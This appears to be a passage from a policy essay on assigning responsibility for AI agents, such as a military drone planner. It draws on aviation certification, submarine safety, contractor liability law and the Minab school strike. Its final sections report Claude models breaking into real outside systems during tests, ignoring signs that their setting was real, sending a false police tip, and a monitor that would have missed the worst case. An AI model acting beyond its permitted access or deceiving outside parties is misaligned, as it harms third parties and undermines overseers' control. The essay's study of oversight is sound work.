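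The House investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing on design issues, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Ending delegation wouldn't have solved this problem, but a technical authority like the Navy's, with the final say on standards, would have made it harder for managers to overrule the experts.

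In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tightened it:

- The FAA has to approve the individual employees who do its work at a manufacturer, and assign safety advisers to them.
- A manufacturer may not interfere with those employees, and managers who do so face civil penalties.
- The FAA may not delegate its decisions on critical design features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.
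- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the aircraft without a command from the pilot.
- Employees of manufacturers have legal protection if they report safety problems.

It is hard to say how well the reforms have worked. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because a factory had left out four bolts. That was a manufacturing failure, not a design failure, but the next month an expert group set up under the Act reported that some Boeing employees still feared retaliation for raising safety concerns. The FAA took over the final check of each new 737 MAX in 2019, and in September 2025 it began letting Boeing do some of these checks again, in alternate weeks.

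The Act suggests which work on the planner a regulator could safely leave to the contractor. The contractor's staff could run the 299 stop trials, provided the regulator chose some of the scenarios and could watch. But if the safety case assumes that the officer on watch will notice a straying drone within ten seconds, the regulator itself should test that assumption, using real officers at the end of a long shift. The contractor should also have to report any increase in what the planner may do without asking, even if the change looks small to the engineers.

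### What carries over to AI agents

Naming a person to own each risk carries over well to AI agents, because the role does not depend on hardware. A two-star officer can own the risk from an AI planner as easily as the risk from an aircraft. A separate technical authority can also set the standard for stopping an agent, as long as it has enough experts. Experts are hard to keep, and although the Navy hired more than 1,000 engineers from 1998, it had a net gain of only 300. An authority for AI agents would need people who understand language models and others who know how soldiers give orders, and few people know both.

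The methods of physical inspection don't work well on AI models. The shipyard inspectors could test 145 joints, estimate how many of the 3,000 were bad and then replace the bad ones. A tester can count how often the planner disobeys, but can't find the faulty part of the model and replace it. A fault in the model also affects all eight drones, whereas a bad joint affects only one submarine.

Software has some advantages over hardware. The Nimrod's safety case assumed that the hot pipes were insulated, but on the real aircraft the insulation had gaps and was in poor condition. A copy of a model doesn't wear out, and a digital fingerprint can show that it is the version the agency tested. Engineers can also read the code for the parts of the planner outside the model, such as the software that cuts off the model's tools and the timer that sends a drone home, and that code may not need to change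 for years. An army could apply SUBSAFE's strict rules about records and repairs to those parts, and put as many essential controls in them as possible.

In civil aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance firm and the airline each make a separate safety argument. The Military Aviation Authority explains that this works because commercial aircraft fly in a stable and well-understood setting. Military flying varies much more, so one duty holder has to be responsible for a single argument covering everything. AI agents, including many civil ones, are closer to the military case, since a customer can ask an office agent to do something its maker never considered. If the AI firm, the contractor and the army each showed that their own part was safe, they could all miss a danger that arises only when the parts work together.

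The hardest difference to manage is the frequency of updates. The 737 MAX was the 12th derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), which is about one every four years since the first 737. An AI firm might replace its model several times a year. The army can repeat the stop test each time, but a senior official also has to accept the risk each time. If one officer were responsible for accepting the risk from 20 agents, and each got a new model every month, the officer would face 240 decisions a year, or about one every working day. An officer with other work to do would soon be signing documents without reading them, as happened with the Nimrod.

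Delegating these decisions to junior staff would weaken the rule that higher risks need more senior approval. Skipping most of the updates would be better. If each agent changed its model only twice a year, apart from urgent security fixes, the officer would have 40 decisions to make a year and more than a week for each. The army would have to weigh the disadvantage of sometimes using an older model than its enemy against the value of an officer who has read the evidence.

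## Finding duties that no party holds, before and after an incident

An officer who reads all the evidence can still miss a duty that nobody listed. Duties often go unassigned when one organisation hands the planner, or information about it, to another, because each can assume that the other has done the work. An army can look for these gaps before the first flight.

### Walking through each handover

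In a handover audit, people from both sides of each handover meet and answer four questions: who hears about a change or a failure, who can stop the agent, who investigates, and who pays. An answer has to name a firm or a post, and whoever holds that post has to accept the job. Before the farmhouse accident, an audit of the planner might have looked like this:

| Handover | Who hears about a problem? | Who can stop the planner? | Who investigates? | Who pays? |
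| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model to integrator | The contractor, if the AI firm mentions it | The contractor | **Nobody named** | Whoever the contract names |
| Acceptance to use | The officer on watch | The officer on watch | The army | The ministry |
| Update to retest | **Nobody named** | The agency, if it knows of the update | The agency | **Nobody named** |
| One command to another | The incoming officer | **Nobody for ten minutes** | Whichever command had the watch | The ministry |
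| Ally to ally | A liaison officer | Only the army that owns the drones | **Nobody named** | **Nobody named** |

Six of the 20 cells are gaps. The gap between commands exists because the outgoing officer logs off at midnight and the incoming officer's controls don't work until ten past. Airline pilots avoid this by saying "you have control" and continuing to fly until the other pilot answers "I have control". The planner's software could enforce the same rule by keeping the outgoing officer's stop command active until the incoming officer has tested theirs.

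Allies need an agreement to cover the duties that neither of them holds. If one army's soldiers see an ally's drone heading for a farmhouse, they have to find the liaison officer while it keeps flying. The two armies could agree that either may order a drone to hold position but only its owner may restart it. They could also agree in advance to investigate any accident together.

A row in the audit can be wrong even if it has no gaps. For example, it might list the officer on watch as the recipient of test results that nobody has ever sent. The agency should therefore stage one mock problem at each handover, as with the mock report of a flaw, and repeat the audit when a supplier, a command or the model changes.

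Some handovers happen only while the software is running. An AI agent can pass part of its task to another company's agent, and Srinivasan points out in a post for a Berkeley law journal that no human chose that combination. The user may not know which other agents took part. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log of every such handover, with a verifiable identity for each agent that is traceable to its developer. Legislators would also have to specify how the developers share liability, perhaps by presuming that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible. An army can mostly avoid the problem by letting the planner call only approved agents. An office agent that books travel across dozens of websites can't work that way, so logs matter more for it.

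### Many hands and four kinds of gap

The political scientist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in 1980. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to identify who is responsible for the result.

A bombing at Bagram Airfield, a US base in Afghanistan, is an example without any AI. The Army knew that Ahmad Nayeb had been involved with the Taliban but approved him for work on the base. A subcontractor of the military contractor Fluor hired him. Fluor was supposed to escort him whenever he left his work site, but it relied on a sign-out system that another Afghan employee ran. In November 2016 Nayeb went undetected for nearly an hour and then set off a bomb that killed five people and wounded 17. The Army's investigators found that Fluor's supervisors had "a poor understanding" of who was responsible for supervising him, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's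 *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Auditors would probably have found the problem if they had asked who watched Nayeb between the vehicle yard and the gate.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The distinction is useful because each kind needs a different remedy.

| Gap | What is missing | With the drone planner | Remedy |
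| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Anyone who fairly deserves blame | Everyone did their duty and a rare failure still killed somebody | Compensation without proof of fault |
| Moral accountability | People who can understand and explain their own part | The officer can't say why the drone moved | Readable logs and training |
| Public accountability | Officials who explain the decision to citizens | The ministry won't say what happened | A published summary |
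| Active responsibility | People who know their duty and are able and willing to do it | Nobody knew that they had to report the update | A named owner with enough authority |

In the audit, an empty cell under "who hears about a problem" or "who can stop the planner" is usually a gap in active responsibility. This kind of gap is the easiest to fix because nobody has been hurt yet. An empty cell under "who investigates" will probably become a gap in accountability after an accident.

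Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against treating one gap as the whole problem. An AI model that explains its choices perfectly would help the officer account for what happened, but it wouldn't make the ministry publish anything. Their classification also deals more with blame and explanation than with money, so the question of who can make whom pay needs separate study.

### When the law leaves nobody to pay

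People generally can't sue a government without its consent, a rule called sovereign immunity. The United States consented to many negligence claims in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, but three of the Act's exceptions matter here. They cover policy judgments (the "discretionary function" exception), the combatant activities of the armed forces in wartime, and claims that arise in a foreign country.

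Suppose the planner belongs to the US Army and drops a drone on a farmhouse in Texas because an officer carelessly ignored an alert. The farmer would have a reasonable chance of winning a lawsuit against the government. If the farmhouse were beside a contested river abroad, the same claim would fail, however careless the officer was. A separate scheme pays some foreign civilians for damage outside combat, and the Pentagon can make voluntary payments to others, but a victim of combat has no right to either. Under a 1950 Supreme Court decision, American soldiers can't sue the government for injuries connected with their service.

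The victim may therefore sue the contractor. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court considered the death of a Marine pilot who drowned after a helicopter crash. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward. The Court created a defence for contractors that meet three conditions. Whether an AI supplier could meet them depends on which part of the planner failed.

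| Condition | The AI firm's general-purpose model | The contractor's planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The government approved precise specifications | Probably not, since the firm designed the model for all its customers | Yes for features the agency specified, such as the route home after losing contact |
| The product matched them | Nothing to match if they don't cover the fault | Yes, if the army flew the version that passed |
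| The supplier warned the government of dangers it knew about | Only if the firm disclosed its known failures | Only if the contractor disclosed its own |

The U.S. Supreme Court repeated in April 2026 that the defence generally doesn't protect a stock product, or one whose specifications don't address the defect. A language model that the public can also use looks much like a stock product. A model that its developer adapts for military work, such as Claude Gov, is a harder case, but only for faults that result from the government's requirements. If the model interprets "near the crossing" loosely and no specification covers that phrase, the AI firm would struggle to use the defence.

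Specifications based on failure rates make the second condition hard to apply. Suppose the contract requires the planner to miss fewer than 1 in 100 stop orders, it misses 1 in 500, and one of those misses kills somebody. The planner meets its specification, but nobody in the government asked it to ignore that order. The contractor would argue that the agency had accepted the failure rate. The victim's family would argue that the agency had accepted the risk of a defect without approving the defect itself. Courts haven't settled which argument should win in cases involving AI.

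The April decision arose from the Bagram bombing. Winston Hencely, a soldier who confronted Nayeb and is now permanently disabled, sued Fluor for negligence. Lower courts dismissed the case on the theory that federal law blocks such suits against contractors working under military command in wartime. The Supreme Court rejected that theory by 6 votes to 3. The suit could go ahead because the Army had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor allegedly did, but Hencely still has to prove negligence.

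The ruling closes one gap, since a contractor that skips a retest the army required can't escape a lawsuit merely because the accident happened in a war. According to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026), contractors are likely to reconsider the risks they take and the prices they charge. Higher prices would be fair if the extra money went to better supervision.

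But the ruling still allows a contractor a defense when a court can fairly treat the challenged conduct as the military's own decision. The choice of a target is probably such a decision. If the army chooses badly and the contractor follows its instructions exactly, the government is immune and the contractor is protected. Detailed specifications improve control, but they can leave more harms for which no party is liable, because they turn more of the contractor's choices into the government's. An agency that writes tight specifications should therefore also arrange compensation for people harmed by a planner that meets them.

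### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an attack destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths, has named 157 of the dead, including 123 children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The school stood in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base. The building had been part of that base until it was fenced off and converted into a school more than a decade earlier.

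The US government had not publicly accepted responsibility by early July, and President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." But a US official told reporters in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Officials have since given similar accounts to several news organisations.

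The failure they describe began with a handover. One analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but the people who prepared targets didn't know, a US official told the Associated Press. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, attributes this to a missed note and computer systems that didn't exchange information. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's sources said senior officials had also ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. Hegseth had also cut the office that was updating the Pentagon's lists of protected sites. Wes Bryant, who once worked there, said it was well known that the list was out of date.

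The part that AI played is less clear. The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main targeting software.

 

Palantir has been Maven's main industry partner since shortly after Google withdrew in 2018, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets in Iran. None of this shows that Maven proposed the school as a target.

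Officials who worked on the Pentagon's unreleased review listed over-reliance on Palantir's software among several preventable failures, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blame people who worked from old information.

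These accounts are compatible, because software can process an outdated record exactly as its designers intended and people can still trust the result too much. Semafor notes that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes, which leaves less time to compare an old satellite photograph with a new one.

Claude's part is even less certain. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) calls it "increasingly certain" that Claude identified the school as a target, but the reporting doesn't support that much confidence. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) is more careful and does not attribute the strike to any AI system. According to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026), the US government has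 also said that it used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, to enable strikes on Iran. Even a finding that a language model was involved therefore wouldn't show whose model it was.

Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). His uncertainty is plausible because Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses its models. For the same reason, Anthropic can't investigate whether Claude contributed to the deaths unless the Pentagon shares the records.

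| Party | Well established | Reported by unnamed officials or disputed | Not public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Palantir supplies Maven | Over-reliance on its software contributed | Whether any model's output affected this target |
| Procurement agency | The Pentagon bought Maven for targeting | Its systems didn't pass on the analyst's note | Whether anyone tested Maven with outdated records |
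| Operator | US forces struck more than 1,000 targets that day | A US missile hit the school after officials ignored warnings | Who approved the target and how long they spent on it |
| National regulator | No independent regulator has published findings | Central Command, which ran the campaign, commissioned the inquiry and reviewed its findings | Whether anyone outside the military has checked them |
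| International body | Iran has complained about the use of AI at the UN Security Council | – | Whether any international inquiry will get the US records |

Auditors could have asked at handover what happens when an analyst learns that a building on a military site has become a school. The answer should have named someone responsible for updating the target record and someone responsible for confirming the change. The specification should also require Maven to show the age of each record and block any target that nobody has rechecked within a set period. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, says in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that armed forces lack AI features for protecting civilians because they seldom request them. By November Palantir had made civilian protection part of its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), but an agency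 still has to request a specific feature and test it.

### Claude models on real systems

Nobody died in the 2026 test incidents, and the developer, Anthropic, has published far more about them. It has disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it had access.

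Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* reports, citing Anthropic's statement, that a company called Irregular built the tests. Anthropic blamed the open connection on a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The failure occurred when the test environment was handed over. Anthropic was the developer, the operator and, in effect, the procurement agency, because it took delivery of that environment. Somebody should have checked it before each run.

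| | Four break-ins during cybersecurity tests | British government test | False police tip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who configured it | Irregular and Anthropic, which misunderstood each other | The UK AI Security Institute, which allowed internet access on purpose | Apparently Anthropic |
| Who was monitoring | Nobody who stopped the runs | Not clear from Anthropic's account | Nobody who noticed at the time |
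| Who detected it | Anthropic, months later | Apparently the institute | Anthropic, about two months later |
| Who reported it | Anthropic, from 30 July | The institute, on 4 August | Anthropic, in October |

The first disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), came nine days after OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a test. That announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 past test runs, and it found three incidents involving six runs. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six.

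The search also missed some records. Anthropic found the fourth incident, from January, only while collecting transcripts for METR to investigate. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic also found that one kind of monitor it had since developed would have missed the worst case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated. An outside investigator should check some of the transcripts by another method.

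Anthropic's explanation changed too. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it thought they were part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real and had recklessly pursued their tasks. It acknowledged relying too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but the change also shows how easily the party under investigation can settle on a convenient first explanation.

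The British case, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), needs a different remedy. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, so closing an accidental connection would not have helped. Somebody needed to set limits on what the model could do online and stop it if it exceeded them.

In the police case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the police system marked it as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case in October, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The audit's question about who hears of a problem should also cover people outside the project. An organisation that gives an agent access to the internet needs someone who will notice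 a message to the police within hours and a contact who can warn the recipient.

No regulator or international body detected any of these cases, as far as the public accounts show. The British institute is a government body, but it was running the test.

### What a useful review needs

An inquiry into a military strike has to establish how old the information was, whether a model affected the choice of target, and whether people had a real chance to reject the target. Fudan University lists questions of this kind. A different party may hold the record needed to answer each one.

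| Question | Record to preserve | Likely holder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Was the information out of date? | The date and source of every item about the target | Intelligence agency |
| Did a model affect the choice? | The exact model, its instructions, inputs and output | The command or the contractor |
| Did the display mislead anyone? | The screen as the officer saw it | Contractor |
| Was the human review real? | Time spent on each target, and how many the reviewers rejected | The command |
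| Did anyone give a warning? | The warning and every reply | Everyone who received it |

The contract should require all holders to freeze these records as soon as anyone reports serious harm. They should also keep a working copy of the model. Anthropic reran its models from points in the original transcripts, changing the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the setting was real did not make Claude Mythos 5 much less likely to continue, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Nobody could have learned this from a written log alone, or after the developer deleted the model.

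The investigator should be independent of every party that might share the blame. In the Minab case, KEYT, a California television station, reported in July that the findings had reached Central Command in April and that an official attributed the delay since then to the need to look further into failures that went back years. That may be true, but it left the command that had carried out the campaign reviewing an inquiry into its own conduct. The investigators could have sent the report to the inspector general and the relevant committees of Congress on the day they sent it to Central Command. Anthropic's agreement with METR looks better. Although Anthropic entered into it voluntarily, it gives METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, for eight weeks or longer if both agree.

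Safety findings should stay separate from punishment, as they will in Britain's investigations of self-driving car accidents. The US Air Force investigates serious aircraft accidents twice. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality and uses what they tell it only to prevent another accident. A separate board gathers its own evidence for legal and disciplinary purposes, and its report is normally public. An army could investigate incidents involving AI agents the same way, giving the logs to both boards but the confidential interviews only to the safety board. Someone who ignored a warning could still face charges, but prosecutors would have to prove their case without that person's confidential statement.

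The safety board should also issue urgent findings before it finishes its investigation. US forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. A warning in the first week that old target records might not show schools could have led other teams to recheck their own. A complete report in April came too late for most of those strikes.

### Does secrecy rule out a public summary?

Armed forces have good reasons to keep parts of such a report secret. An enemy can plant false information if it learns which sources a targeting team trusts, and can time a deception if it learns how old a record may get before anyone rechecks it. A public admission may also serve as propaganda. The Associated Press reported that Amnesty International had found the Iranian authorities exploited the suffering of the Minab families for propaganda.

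These are reasons to limit the detail. A summary could explain that the target record was out of date and that an analyst's correction never reached the people who needed it, and name the office that must now recheck such records. That would tell an enemy very little, most of it has already appeared in the press, and staying silent didn't prevent the propaganda.

The Pentagon has published this kind of information before. Less than a month after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021, it accepted responsibility and explained what had happened. Nobody was disciplined, so a public account doesn't guarantee consequences, but this one gave the families and Congress something specific to challenge.

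The delay over Minab is harder to justify. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported the demands for publication. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the findings until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. If that is right, the timing had more to do with the elections than with keeping information from the enemy. The Pentagon still hadn't released the findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

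A deadline would make such delays harder. The army could be required to publish a summary within 90 days unless a named official outside the command explained to Congress in writing what harm publication would do. Investigators with security clearance would see everything and state publicly whether cuts made for the published summary had changed the conclusions. The summary would also help people unconnected to the incident. Anthropic found its own break-ins because OpenAI had published an account of a similar failure, and another army with old target records could learn just as much from the Minab summary.
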